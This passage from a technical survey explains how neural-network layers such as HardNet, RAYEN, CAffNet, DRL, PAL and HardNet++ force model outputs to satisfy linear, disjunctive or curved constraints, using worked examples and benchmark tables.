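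With several limits, HardNet usually doesn't return the nearest point that satisfies them, because it leaves the weighted sum in every already satisfied limit unchanged. For example, a predicted maximum of 12 and minimum of 14 already meet a requirement that the minimum be at least 5. Adding that requirement still changes the correction, because HardNet must then keep the minimum at 14. It therefore raises the maximum and returns (14, 14).

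The proof requires *A* to have full row rank, meaning that no row is a weighted sum of the others. *A* therefore cannot have more rows than there are outputs, a limit that is easy to exceed. Suppose both haemoglobin values must lie between 5 and 20. Adding these bounds to the original rule gives three rows for two outputs, so *AA*ᵀ has no inverse. The general pseudoinverse exists for every matrix, but using it here turns (12, 14) into about (12.67, 13.33), which still leaves the maximum below the minimum.

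HardNet works well when the condition holds. Min and Azizan trained networks to solve optimisation problems with 100 variables, 50 equalities and 50 inequalities, the most constraints that full row rank allows for that many variables. They compared HardNet with the conventional solver IPOPT and with DC3, a method by Donti and colleagues that computes some outputs from the equalities and then reduces violations of the inequalities in small steps. Among solutions that satisfy the constraints, a lower objective is better.

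| Method | Objective | Largest inequality violation | Largest equality violation | Time for the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPOPT | −14.28 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1,182 ms |
| Plain network | −27.43 | 12.1 | 15.1 | 0.32 ms |
| Penalty training | −13.13 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.37 ms |
| DC3 | −12.57 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.61 ms |
| HardNet | −14.10 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.69 ms |

The plain network's solutions violate all 50 equality constraints, so its low objective is of no use. HardNet came within about 1% of the solver's objective in less than a hundredth of the time.

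### Solving for the nearest point

Finding the nearest point that satisfies several linear limits means minimising a squared distance subject to those limits, which is a quadratic program. There is generally no formula for the answer, but standard solvers find it. Amos and Kolter's OptNet (2017) put such programs inside neural networks as layers, and later work extended the idea to other convex problems.

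Training through a solver requires the derivative of its solution with respect to the raw output. This is easy to find in the haemoglobin example. As long as the raw output breaks the rule, both final values equal the average of the raw ones, so raising either raw value by 0.1 raises both final values by 0.05. In larger problems, the program could trace the derivative back through every step of the solver, but this uses a lot of memory. Implicit differentiation instead uses only the equations that hold at the solution. It solves one system of linear equations to find how the solution must change with the raw output to keep satisfying them.

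*Πnet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) describes a fast layer of this kind. The layer accepts input-dependent linear limits and many other convex ones, and treats the allowed set as the overlap of two sets that are each easy to project onto. For the haemoglobin rule, it adds a variable *d*. One set contains the points where *d* = maximum − minimum, and the other contains those where *d* ≥ 0. The Douglas-Rachford algorithm projects onto the two sets in turn, with corrections that steer it towards the point in both sets that is nearest to the network's original output.

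With one simple choice of settings, successive passes starting from (12, 14) give (12.67, 13.33), (12.89, 13.11) and (12.96, 13.04). Each pass cuts the violation to a third of its previous size, so the result approaches (13, 13) but never reaches it. In general, Πnet's output after a finite number of passes likewise satisfies the equalities exactly but the inequalities only within a tolerance. Strictly speaking, Πnet is therefore a constraint layer only in the limit of infinitely many passes, although the remaining error can be made too small to matter in most uses.

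Grontas and colleagues tested Πnet on the same family of optimisation problems as HardNet, including a version with 1,000 variables. They counted a solution as optimal if it violated no limit by more than 0.001 and its objective value was within 5% of the solver's. Πnet met both conditions by a clear margin, while DC3's violations on the large problems were too big for practical use. Replacing Πnet's projection with a general-purpose differentiable solver raised the training time on the large problems to about 14 hours. DC3 made predictions slightly faster than Πnet.

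*LMI-Net* (2026) uses the same algorithm for linear matrix inequalities, which require a matrix built from the outputs to have no negative eigenvalues. Some other curved limits don't need repeated passes. One is the second-order cone constraint, which limits the length of a vector by a linear expression. Such a constraint can keep a robot's foot from slipping, which happens if the sideways force on it exceeds a fixed multiple of the force pressing it down. If that multiple is 1 and the network predicts a sideways force of 14 and a downward force of 12, the nearest allowed forces are 13 and 13, with the sideways direction unchanged.

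*SOC-Net* (Oh, Min and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula where it applies and otherwise solves one equation in one unknown for each limit. Stopping the calculation early makes the correction less accurate, but the output still complies because the layer turns any approximate solution into a point on the boundary. The limits must be separable, meaning that one output can achieve any combination of corrections for the individual limits, as is the case for friction limits on different feet.

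### Moving along a ray

A layer can also start from a point known to be allowed. RAYEN, a method by Tordesillas and colleagues, fixes an anchor point strictly inside the allowed set and draws a straight line from it to the raw output. If the raw output is outside the set, the layer returns the point where the line crosses the boundary. Because the set is convex, every point on the line up to that crossing is allowed.

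Suppose the anchor is (14, 10). The maximum exceeds the minimum by 4 at the anchor and falls short of it by 2 at (12, 14), so the line crosses the boundary 4/6 of the way along, at about (12.67, 12.67). With many linear limits, the layer calculates the crossing for each one and stops at the one nearest the anchor. This is very fast, but the result depends on the anchor. An anchor of (15, 11) would give (13, 13) instead.

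Schneider and Kuhn (2026), in *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning*, modify this construction so that the output never reaches the boundary. Their layer computes

*p*(*z*) = *z*₀ + *r* × (*q*(*z*) − *z*₀),

where *z*₀ is the anchor and *q*(*z*) is RAYEN's output, or *z* itself if it already complies. The factor *r* grows with the distance between *z* and the anchor but always stays below 1. If *r* is 0.9 in the example, the output is (12.8, 12.4).

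RAYEN maps all outside points on a ray to the same point, and orthogonal projection also merges many raw outputs into one. Soft-radial projection gives every raw output its own result, which is meant to make training easier. However, it also pulls raw outputs that already comply towards the anchor, so Schneider and Kuhn intend it for training, not for post-processing. It also can't return a point on the boundary. For example, a patient with only one blood test has the same maximum and minimum, which the layer can approach but never produce exactly.

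### Many limits that change with the input

Ray-based methods need an anchor, a point known to satisfy the limits, for every allowed set. If the limits change with each input, finding an anchor can be as hard as finding a compliant prediction. HardNet needs no anchor, but its rank condition restricts how many limits it can handle.

*CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removes the rank condition by trying many small groups of limits, each with at most as many limits as there are outputs. For each group, the layer treats the limits as equalities and moves the raw output to a point where they hold. It discards any point that breaks another limit and returns the remaining point nearest the raw output.

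At least one candidate always satisfies every limit. If the allowed set has corners, a few limits hold with equality at each corner and the corner also satisfies the rest, so one of the groups gives that corner as a candidate. If there are no corners, the same argument works with an edge or a flat face. For example, if both haemoglobin values must lie between 5 and 20 and the maximum can't be below the minimum, there are five one-sided limits and 15 groups of one or two. The group that contains only "maximum = minimum" gives (13, 13), which complies and is the nearest candidate. A second trained network can move a candidate along its boundary, for example from (13, 13) to (14, 14), if that suits the task better.

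The number of groups grows quickly, exceeding 600,000 for 20 limits on 10 outputs. The final output can also jump when a small change in the raw output makes a different candidate the nearest.

Zhao and colleagues tested CAffNet on small optimisation problems with five outputs, three equalities and five inequalities, a combination that HardNet's condition rules out. HardNet violated almost every equality, while CAffNet violated none and had an average objective of −0.343, compared with −0.349 for IPOPT. CAffNet took 1.3 seconds for 1,000 problems, IPOPT 25.7 seconds and HardNet 0.002 seconds. A reduced version of CAffNet that tries only single limits and the largest groups reached the same objective in 0.7 seconds.

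Constante Flores, Chen and Li (2025), in *Enforcing Hard Linear Constraints in Deep Learning Models with Decision Rules*, keep the ray but calculate its anchor from the input. A decision rule is a formula that gives a safe output for every input in a stated range. Here it is a linear function, and an optimisation program finds it once, before use, leaving as much room as possible between the safe output and the limits. The layer then blends the ordinary network's output with the safe one:

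output = (1 − *α*) × network output + *α* × safe output.

It uses the smallest *α* that satisfies every limit. If the safe output is (14, 10), the prediction (12, 14) needs *α* = 2/(2 + 4) = 1/3, which again gives (12.67, 12.67).

This method handles many input-dependent limits with very little computation per prediction, but its guarantee covers only the stated range of inputs. Outside that range, the "safe" output may itself break a limit. The method also fails if no linear rule gives safe outputs over the whole range, even when every input has compliant outputs.

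The main test was to choose power stations' output based on electricity demand, using a simplified linear model of the grid. The largest grid has 200 connection points, 1,527 outputs, 452 equalities and 1,044 inequalities. The cost gap is the average amount by which the cost exceeds the optimum.

| Method | Cost gap | Worst inequality violation | Time per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi (conventional solver) | 0% | 0 | 5.5 ms |
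| Decision-rule layer | 0.99% | 0 | 2.5 ms |
| Safe output alone | 11.54% | 0 | 0.9 ms |
| Alternating projections | 0.72% | 0.057 | 217.9 ms |
| DC3 | 18.89% | 0.235 | 338.8 ms |

The comparison with the safe output alone shows how much the trained network contributes. The layer is only about twice as fast as Gurobi, and it loses this advantage on small problems. On a bond portfolio with 16 outputs, Gurobi found the optimum in 0.2 ms, while the layer took 2.8 ms and its results were 2.35% worse on average. A neural network adds little when the objective is known and an exact solver is that fast.

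### Comparing the designs

The table leaves aside rounding errors, which affect every method.

| Design | Limits accepted | Compliance | Work per prediction | Needed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable-by-variable repair | Linear, with fixed coefficients | Exact | One pass through the variables | An order and the elimination |
| HardNet | Linear, input-dependent, full row rank | Exact | One formula | Nothing beyond the limits |
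| Πnet | Many convex types, input-dependent | Inequalities within a tolerance | Many cheap passes | A number of passes |
| SOC-Net | Separable second-order cones, input-dependent | Exact | A formula or one equation per limit | Nothing beyond the limits |
| RAYEN, soft-radial projection | Convex | Exact | One crossing point | A safe anchor for each allowed set |
| CAffNet | Any number of linear limits, input-dependent | Exact | Possibly very many candidates | Nothing beyond the limits |
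| Decision-rule layer | Linear, input-dependent | Exact within the stated inputs | One blend | The range of inputs and a safe rule |

Schneider and Kuhn compared several of these designs on the task of dividing money among 11 assets, with at most 25% in each. They trained each network to maximise the Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by its variability, after trading costs. The shares must also add up to 1, which gives the constraint matrix 12 rows for 11 outputs, one more than HardNet can handle, so they had to add a further correction to HardNet's predictions, as they did for DC3.

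| Layer | Sharpe ratio (standard deviation) | Time per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal projection | 0.44 (0.13) | 5.81 ms |
| DC3 | 0.25 (0.18) | 8.44 ms |
| HardNet | 0.46 (0.21) | 6.87 ms |
| RAYEN | 0.60 (0.06) | 0.68 ms |
| Soft-radial projection | 0.70 (0.06) | 0.76 ms |

The ray methods were about eight times as fast as orthogonal projection and also gave better portfolios. Soft-radial projection beat a network without the 25% limit, which scored 0.65. Some of its advantage may come from the anchor rather than from easier training. The layer pulls every portfolio towards this anchor, a fixed and evenly spread portfolio, which discourages trading. Its portfolios did change much less from one period to the next than those of the other methods.

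Soft-radial projection lost its advantage over RAYEN on a second task, which was sending taxis to 150 city zones. Both methods served 84% of the demand, as did HardNet and DC3, while orthogonal projection served 72%. The ray methods were again the fastest, at under 1 ms per prediction. Changes in the number of available taxis altered the size of the allowed set but not its shape, so one anchor scaled to the fleet size was enough.

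## What if the allowed region is disconnected or curved?

Most of the layers for numerical limits need the allowed set to be convex, and a single "or" in a requirement can make it non-convex. For example, a machine that vibrates dangerously at speeds between 3 and 6 might be allowed to run only between 1 and 3 or between 6 and 8.

"If" has the same effect as "or", because "if A, then B" means "not A, or B". Stoian and Giunchiglia use a dataset of house prices called House, which comes with the rule that a house in zip code 98004 or 98005 costs more than $400,000. A $200,000 house in 98003 satisfies the rule, and so does a $500,000 house in 98005. The point halfway between them is a $350,000 house in 98004, which breaks the rule.

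A non-convex set can have two separate pieces, like the allowed speeds, or a single piece with a hole in it, like the places where a pedestrian can walk around a building. Its boundary can also be curved, as around a round obstacle, and then no finite list of linear inequalities describes it exactly.

### Why a continuous layer can't use two separate regions

A continuous function has no jumps, so a small enough change in its input changes its output only slightly. Suppose a speed must be at most 3 or at least 6, and a continuous layer maps one raw number to a speed in the first region and another to a speed in the second. As the raw number moves between these two values, the output must pass through every speed in between, including forbidden ones such as 4.5. A continuous layer that always outputs an allowed speed can therefore use only one of the two regions.

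The same argument works in any number of dimensions. A space is connected if it can't be split into two non-empty, non-overlapping open parts, where a part is open if every point in it has some room around it inside the part. Let *P* be a continuous layer on a connected space of raw outputs, and let the allowed set consist of regions *A* and *B* with a gap between them. The raw outputs that *P* sends to *A* form an open part, because a small enough change in the raw output can't move the result across the gap, and the same is true of *B*. These two parts cover the whole space without overlapping, so one of them must be empty, which means *P* never produces an output in the corresponding region. This is a case of the standard theorem that a continuous function maps a connected space to a connected one, stated for example in *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025).

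The limit also applies to the network and layer together if the possible inputs form a connected space and the network is continuous, as most are. It doesn't apply if the input contains a yes-or-no switch, since the network can then use one region for each setting. *Morphological Flow Matching* (2026) proves a version for generators that turn random noise into data in one step. No continuous function can produce data that lie in separate regions from noise on a connected space. A continuous function does exist if the data are sparse between two clusters, but it has to be very steep where its output crosses the sparse area.

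Convex sets don't have this problem. Schneider and Kuhn prove that a network ending in their soft-radial layer can approximate, as closely as desired, any continuous function whose values are all allowed. Oh and colleagues prove the same for the friction-type limits that SOC-Net handles.

A layer that uses both speed ranges therefore has to jump. If it returns the nearest allowed speed, a raw output of 4.4 becomes 3 and one of 4.6 becomes 6, so a difference of 0.2 grows to 3. The layer is also harder to train because it returns 3 for every raw output between 3 and 4.5, so its derivative there is zero. If the correct speed is 6 and the raw output is 4.4, the loss is large, but its gradient through this output is zero and doesn't push the raw output up.

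### The Disjunctive Refinement Layer

Stoian and Giunchiglia's Disjunctive Refinement Layer (DRL) allows the jump. Its requirements can combine linear inequalities with "and", "or" and "not" in any way, but can't contain quantifiers such as "for every". DRL first rewrites them as clauses with inequalities in place of labels. The speed rule becomes three clauses: "speed ≥ 1", "speed ≤ 3, or speed ≥ 6" and "speed ≤ 8".

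With a single variable, the layer leaves a value unchanged if it satisfies all the clauses. Otherwise, it finds the closest boundary on each side that satisfies them and moves the value to the nearer one, which is the nearest allowed value.

With several variables, DRL works like the layer for linear limits, settling them one at a time in a chosen order after an elimination step. Ordinary Fourier-Motzkin elimination only handles limits joined by "and", so Stoian and Giunchiglia extend it with a rule called cutting-plane resolution. In its simplest form, the clauses

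"*x* ≥ *L*, or *F*" and "*x* ≤ *U*, or *G*"

together imply

"*L* ≤ *U*, or *F*, or *G*".

If neither *F* nor *G* holds, *x* must be at least *L* and at most *U*, which is possible only if *L* ≤ *U*. If the clauses contain several bounds on *x*, the new clause includes an inequality of this form for every pair of a lower and an upper bound.

Their main example has five variables and three clauses:

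- *x*₅ ≥ *x*₁
- *x*₅ ≤ *x*₂, or *x*₅ ≥ *x*₃
- *x*₅ ≤ *x*₄

If the first four values are 1, 3, 6 and 8, these are the speed rules for *x*₅. But here the network also predicts the boundaries, and some boundaries leave no allowed value for *x*₅.

To eliminate *x*₅, the program combines the first two clauses to get "*x*₁ ≤ *x*₂, or *x*₅ ≥ *x*₃". It then combines this with the third clause to get "*x*₁ ≤ *x*₂, or *x*₃ ≤ *x*₄". The first and third clauses give "*x*₁ ≤ *x*₄". The layer needs only the two results without *x*₅, because they guarantee that *x*₅ has an allowed value. If *x*₁ is at most both *x*₂ and *x*₄, then *x*₅ can equal *x*₁. If *x*₁ and *x*₃ are both at most *x*₄, then *x*₅ can equal *x*₄.

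Suppose the raw output is (4, 3, 6, 5, 4.5). The layer keeps the first three values. Since 4 is more than 3, the derived clause requires *x*₄ to be at least 6, so the layer raises it from 5 to 6. *x*₅ must lie between 4 and 6 and be either at most 3 or at least 6, so it must be 6. The output is (4, 3, 6, 6, 6). Without the derived clauses, the layer would have kept *x*₄ at 5 and had no valid value for *x*₅.

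Stoian and Giunchiglia prove that the output always complies if the requirements don't contradict each other. They also prove that it is optimal for the chosen order, meaning that once the earlier values are settled, no compliant output has the next value closer to its raw value. The output as a whole may not be the nearest compliant one, however. The original order changes one value by 1 and another by 1.5, but if *x*₂ comes last, the layer returns (4, 4.5, 6, 5, 4.5), which changes only one value, by 1.5.

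The program skips many combinations that it can prove unnecessary, but in the worst case elimination can still produce a very large number of clauses, as with linear limits.

### Results on synthetic tables

Stoian and Giunchiglia tested DRL by adding it to the five table generators from the earlier work on linear limits, using five datasets. Without DRL, more than half of the generated rows broke a requirement in 13 of the 25 combinations of generator and dataset, but with DRL no rows did in any combination. The table gives the range of violation rates across the generators and the average time to produce 1,000 rows. Rejection sampling, the obvious alternative, discards every row that breaks a requirement and generates another.

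| Dataset | Violation rate without repair | Time without repair | Time with rejection sampling | Time with DRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL | 7.3–22.8% | 0.15 s | 0.37 s | 0.22 s |
| CCS | 16.9–78.5% | 0.08 s | 0.83 s | 0.13 s |
| LCLD | 7.1–70.4% | 0.07 s | 1.54 s | 0.14 s |
| Heloc | 44.9–80.6% | 0.06 s | 0.66 s | 0.10 s |
| House | 100% | 0.05 s | No result in 24 hours | 0.13 s |

On House, every row from all five generators broke a requirement, so rejection sampling left no data. On the other four datasets, it produced compliant rows. In 17 of 20 cases, classifiers trained on these rows had a lower F1 score on real data than classifiers trained on the unfiltered rows. For the generator TVAE on Heloc, the score fell from 0.717 to 0.420. Discarding rows probably distorts the data by removing some kinds of example much more often than others.

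DRL raised the F1 score in 19 of the 20 cases. The exception was TableGAN on CCS, where the score fell from 0.196 to 0.163. The largest gain was for GOGGLE on the same dataset, from 0.039 to 0.253.

Adding the "or" rules to the linear requirements brings a smaller benefit, mainly in compliance. The older layer, which enforces only the linear requirements, still left more than half of the rows non-compliant in 5 of the 25 combinations. DRL's F1 score was higher than that layer's in only 13 of 20 cases, and the difference on two other measures of usefulness was not statistically significant.

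### Learning which alternative to use

The derivative is zero between 3 and 4.5 because a single raw number has to determine both the region and the position within it. *MultiplexNet* (Hoernle, Karampatsis and colleagues, 2021) separates these two choices. It writes the requirements as alternatives joined by "or", where each alternative is a set of conditions joined by "and". Each alternative has its own formula for turning the raw output into a compliant one, and the network also learns a probability for each alternative.

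For "*x* ≥ 2, or *x* ≤ −2", the two formulas are *g*(*z*) + 2 and −*g*(−*z*) − 2. Here *z* is the raw output and *g*(*z*) = ln(1 + e^*z*), which is always positive. A raw output of 0.5 becomes 2.97 under the first formula and −2.47 under the second. During training, the loss averages over the alternatives, weighted by their probabilities, so the gradient reaches both formulas and the choice between them. The formulas also change values that already comply (the first turns 2.5 into 4.58), so the network has to be trained with the layer in place.

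Hoernle and colleagues tested this on photographs of objects from 100 classes, divided into 20 groups such as trees. They required the network to give nearly all of the probability to one group, even if it was unsure about the class within that group.

| Method | Correct class | Correct group | Compliant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 75.0% | 84.0% | 83.8% |
| DL2 penalty | 75.3% | 84.3% | 85.8% |
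| Network that predicts the group, then the class | 71.2% | 84.7% | 100% |
| MultiplexNet | 74.4% | 85.4% | 100% |

MultiplexNet scored best on groups and lost little on classes, whereas the network designed by hand for this hierarchy lost almost four points. MultiplexNet's weakness is that its list of alternatives can get long. Ten clauses with two members each can produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 alternatives, and the network has to learn to choose among them.

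### Spreading probability over the regions

A layer can also avoid the topological limit by outputting a probability distribution instead of a single value. Probability can shift smoothly from one region to another without any of it lying in the gap. *A Probabilistic Neuro-symbolic Layer for Algebraic Constraint Satisfaction* (Kurscheidt and colleagues) presents the probabilistic algebraic layer (PAL), which takes this approach. PAL renormalises as the semantic probabilistic layer does, but over numbers instead of labels. It accepts the same kinds of formula as DRL.

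The total probability of the allowed set is now an integral over a region that may have many pieces. Computing it is #P-hard in general, which means at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. The circuits that make the sums easy for labels have no equivalent here, so PAL uses polynomials. Suppose the density before the layer is λ₀ + λ₁*y* + λ₂*y*², where *y* is the speed and the network supplies the three λs. Over the allowed speeds, the integral of 1 is 4, that of *y* is 18 and that of *y*² is about 107.3. The total is therefore

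4λ₀ + 18λ₁ + 107.3λ₂.

The three integrals depend only on the requirement, so a program computes them once, before training. For each new input, the layer only fills in the λs. To compute the integrals in more dimensions, the program splits the allowed set into convex pieces, then splits each piece into simplices (triangles, in two dimensions), on which it can integrate polynomials exactly.

A density can't be negative, so PAL builds its polynomials from squares. If the network produces (*y* − 4)², the integral over the allowed speeds is 27.3, and the range from 6 to 8 gets 68% of the probability. Every speed drawn from this distribution complies, but the distribution's mean, about 5.5, does not. A system that needs one speed has to draw a sample or take the most probable value, which can jump.

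Kurscheidt and colleagues tested PAL on aerial footage of people, cars and bicycles on the Stanford campus. In two scenes, they marked by hand the areas that nobody can enter, then trained networks to predict a traveller's other positions from five observed points. A network that outputs a mixture of bell-shaped distributions put about 20% of its probability in forbidden areas in one scene and 15% in the other, and up to 70% for some journeys. DeepSeaProbLog, an earlier method that only encourages compliance, put 49% and 36% in the forbidden areas of the two scenes. PAL put none there and gave the true positions a higher probability density on average, so compliance did not reduce accuracy.

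In a related test on the same maps, the largest integral took 17 seconds to compute, which is a short time for a calculation that runs only once. But these predictions have only two outputs. The number of pieces and terms can grow quickly with the number of outputs, so the method seems best suited to complicated requirements on a few outputs.

### The nearest point across all regions

DRL's result depends on how the variables are ordered. *DisjunctiveNet* (Pal and Li, 2026) instead searches for the compliant output with the smallest total change across all variables. Its layer also accepts requirements that vary with the input.

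Replacing the allowed set with its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it, can let in forbidden values. For the speed rule, the hull is the range from 1 to 8, which includes the forbidden 4.5. Pal and Li avoid this by adding the distance to the raw output as an extra coordinate before taking the hull. With a raw output of 4.4, the closest point in the lower range is 3, at a distance of 1.4, and the closest in the upper range is 6, at a distance of 1.6. On a graph of distance against speed, the bottom edge of the hull between these ranges is the straight line from (3, 1.4) to (6, 1.6). The hull's lowest point is (3, 1.4), so the layer returns 3. Finding that point is a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear limits, which standard solvers handle well.

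The guarantee requires the solver to return a corner of the hull, because corners always comply but other lowest points may not. If the raw output is exactly 4.5, for example, both distances are 1.5, so the line is level and every point on it is equally low, including the forbidden (4.5, 1.5). The simplex method returns a corner, but some other solvers need an extra step to do so.

With several rules, the layer has to form every combination of their alternatives before taking the hull. If each rule has two alternatives, *k* active rules give up to 2ᵏ combinations. Pal and Li measured 13 milliseconds per prediction with five active rules and 920 milliseconds with ten. A faster version takes a hull for each rule separately and needed only 8 milliseconds for ten rules, but its output can violate the rules. The joint search is slow compared with DRL, which takes about 0.1 milliseconds per row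 on its own benchmarks.

The closest point often stays the same when the raw output moves, so the derivatives used in training are often zero, as before. Pal and Li therefore compute the gradient from a slightly smoothed version of the problem but still use the exact solution as the output.

In one test, the network had to identify types of blood cell from gene activity, with rules such as "if this gene is active enough, one of these cell types must have a high probability". The layer helped when data were scarce, raising the F1 score from 0.232 to 0.326 with 12 training cells, but it lowered the score from 0.709 to 0.666 with 469. The main results give 100% compliance for cells whose rules don't contradict each other, whereas the detailed tables give between 88% and 95%. Contradictory rules may explain the difference, since the layer passes the raw output through unchanged when rules conflict.

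### Curved limits

Linear inequalities can approximate a curved boundary, but a close fit may take many of them, and nonlinear equations are even harder to approximate. The equations for alternating current in a power grid, for example, involve products of voltages and sines of angles. Exact methods exist for some curved sets. *DiffSlack* (2026) describes one that covers any set homeomorphic to a ball, meaning that the set can be continuously and reversibly deformed into a ball. The method doesn't cover regions with holes or gaps, and it needs an additional trained network.

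*HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) presents a more general method that corrects the output in many small steps. At each step, the layer approximates every requirement by a straight one with the same value and slope at the current point, and computes

*y*ₖ₊₁ = *y*ₖ − *J*ᵀ(*JJ*ᵀ + ε*I*)⁻¹ *r*(*y*ₖ).

Here *r* contains the amount by which *y*ₖ breaks each requirement, and *J* contains the slopes. With straight limits and ε = 0, this is the original HardNet formula, which needs only one step. A positive ε, called damping, keeps the steps short enough for the approximation to be useful. HardNet leaves satisfied limits exactly as they are, which can block every route to a curved region. Damping loosens this behavior and removes the restriction on the number of limits.

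Suppose a point in the plane must lie exactly 2 units from the origin, so that *y*₁² + *y*₂² = 4. Starting from (1, 0) with ε = 0.3, the first coordinate becomes 2.395, then 2.037, then 2.001, getting arbitrarily close to 2 without ever reaching it.

The paper proves that the violations shrink exponentially under certain conditions. Let *V* be half the sum of the squared violations. Its slope must not change faster than some rate *L*, the requirements must not be too steep, and *V* must satisfy the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PŁ) condition, which requires its slope to be large wherever *V* is large. If these conditions hold and ε is greater than *L*/2, every step multiplies *V* by at most some fixed *q* below 1. With *q* = 0.9, for example, 132 steps are enough to reduce *V* from 1 to a millionth.

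The theorem covers some non-convex sets, but its conditions fail for every disconnected set and for the area around an obstacle. At the origin, for example, the slope of *y*₁² + *y*₂² is zero, so a raw output of (0, 0) never moves, although it breaks the requirement badly. No choice of ε prevents this. When the conditions hold, the steps converge to a continuous function that leaves every compliant output unchanged. If the allowed set had two separate regions, this function would reach both, which the topological limit rules out. The conditions also fail around an obstacle because no continuous function can send every point of a disc to its edge while leaving the edge in place.

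The method can still work well where the theorem doesn't apply. The main test was planning ten steps for a small wheeled robot that has to drive around an elliptical obstacle. The plan has 50 variables and 80 requirements, including the robot's equations of motion. The table shows the results, including the largest violation of each kind, for 100 starting positions after 500 correction steps.

| | HardNet++ | DC3 | Penalty training |
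|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost above the solver's | 1.4% | 13.6% | 24.8% |
| Equations of motion | 0.058 | 0 | 0.209 |
| Limits on speed and turning | 0.010 | 0.021 | 0.109 |
| Obstacle | 0.006 | 0.066 | 0.045 |

HardNet++ had by far the lowest cost and the smallest violations of the inequalities, but DC3 satisfied the equations of motion exactly. The test used a damping of 0.3, whereas the theorem would require a damping of more than 1, because the equations of motion alone make *L* at least 2.

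### Making the correction faster

Running hundreds of steps is slow when there are many requirements. At each step, the layer in *Scaling Up Nonlinear Constraint Enforcement in Neural Networks via Adaptive Screening* (Goertzen, Bae and Azizan, 2026) therefore uses all the equations but only those inequalities that the current output breaks or nearly breaks. The exponential bound still holds under the same conditions.

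One test used a standard model of a power grid with 118 connection points, where the network chooses the generators' output and the voltages. Of the 835 requirements, 372 limit the flow through the lines, and screening kept an average of 21.5 of these per step. With screening and 100 steps, the solutions met the requirements about as well and cost about as much as with 500 steps and no screening, while the time per prediction fell from 34.4 to 6.1 milliseconds. The solver IPOPT took 11.4 seconds, but it ran on an ordinary processor, while the network ran on a graphics card.

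Screening saves time mainly because the layer needs fewer steps. With 100 steps and no screening, the layer took 7.5 milliseconds, but its outputs still violated the requirements noticeably. They also cost less than IPOPT's solution in all 200 test cases, which is a warning sign because violating the requirements can lower the cost. Each satisfied limit in the formula holds the output back a little, so hundreds of irrelevant ones slow it down. A version that ignored every satisfied limit needed 500 steps, and its solutions cost 2.1% more than IPOPT's, compared with 0.2% more for the screened version, probably because its corrections pushed cheap generators away from their limits.

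Screening can make the output for one input depend on which others are in the batch, because the layer keeps the same requirements for the whole batch. Someone who wants reproducible predictions would have to run the inputs one at a time or always group them the same way.

Nguyen and Donti's *FSNet* (2025) corrects the network's prediction with a general optimisation method, which starts from that prediction and searches for a point that minimises the total violation. Training takes this search into account. The guarantee also relies on smoothness and the PŁ condition, but in the experiments violations were negligible even on problems that break these assumptions. On non-convex problems, FSNet often found better solutions than traditional solvers, which can stop at a poor solution.

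### Exact and approximate compliance

The methods differ in what they guarantee, leaving rounding errors aside. "Linear formulas" are linear inequalities joined by "and", "or" and "not".

| Method | Requirements | Guarantee | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRL | Linear formulas | Exact | Elimination finishes |
| MultiplexNet | Linear formulas | Exact | The list of alternatives is short enough |
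| PAL | Linear formulas | Exact for every sample | Few outputs |
| DisjunctiveNet | Linear formulas, input-dependent | Exact | The solver returns a corner |
| HardNet++, with or without screening | Curved, input-dependent | Within a tolerance | Regularity and enough steps |
| FSNet | Curved, input-dependent | Within a tolerance | Regularity and enough steps |

With the first four methods, users can usually tell in advance that a condition fails, because the compilation runs out of time or memory or they pick the wrong solver. With the last two, whether a condition fails may depend on the individual raw output, as with the point at the origin. The constants in the convergence theorem are hard to calculate for a real system, so users normally choose the number of steps by experiment.

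There are two ways to make an approximate method safer. If the robot's plans never enter the obstacle by more than a known margin, the designer can enlarge the obstacle by that margin. This doesn't work for equations, which allow no margin. The program can also check the final output and switch to a safe default if the check fails, which makes the guarantee exact for inequalities.

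## Can a requirement mention the input, or compare two inputs?

Several of the layers for numerical limits accept bounds that depend on the input. Other requirements refer to inputs in different ways:

- Some depend on values that a program can read directly, as in "if the obstacle is within 10 metres, brake".
- Some depend on what an image or text contains, as in "if a pedestrian is present, do not accelerate".
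- Some compare predictions on different inputs, as in "a larger house never gets a lower price". Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi (2026), in *SMiLE*, call these relational.

A layer can enforce the braking rule exactly, but it can enforce the pedestrian rule only as well as the network recognises pedestrians. It can hardly enforce the price rule at all.

### Blending predictors for measured conditions

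An "if" statement is enough to enforce the braking rule, but the output then jumps when the distance reaches 10 metres. *Safe Predictors for Enforcing Input-Output Specifications* (Mell, Brown and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that avoids the jump. Suppose a car must brake with 0.7 to 1 of its full force when an obstacle is within 10 metres, and with 0.5 to 0.8 when a sensor's reading of road wetness is above a set level. The method uses a separate predictor for each of four cases: neither rule applies, only the obstacle rule applies, only the wetness rule applies, or both apply. Each predictor can only output values that satisfy the rules that apply in its case. For example, the predictor for "both" can only output 0.7 to 0.8.

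The final output is a weighted average of the four predictors' outputs. Each rule has a proximity function *s*(*x*), which is 0 wherever the rule applies and rises smoothly towards 1 further away. Each predictor's weight is the product of 1 − *s* for every rule it obeys and *s* for every rule it ignores, divided by the sum of these products over all four predictors.

Suppose an obstacle is 8 metres away and the road is slightly too dry for the wetness rule, so the proximity values are 0 and 0.4. The weights are 0.4 for "obstacle only", 0.6 for "both" and 0 for the other two. If the "obstacle only" and "both" predictors output 0.95 and 0.75, the car brakes with 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.83 of its full force. As the road gets wetter, the output falls smoothly to 0.75.

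Where a rule applies, its proximity value is 0, so every predictor that doesn't enforce the rule has zero weight. The remaining predictors all satisfy the rule, and so does their weighted average, because the set of outputs the rule allows is convex. This proof holds for any network weights.

The method works only with convex output sets, and it may need up to 2ᶜ predictors for *c* rules. Both limits affected Mell and colleagues' test on VerticalCAS, a simplified aircraft collision-avoidance system. A network scores nine possible instructions to the pilot, called advisories, and the system issues the highest-scoring one. The rule was that an advisory must not have the highest score if following it could make a near collision unavoidable.

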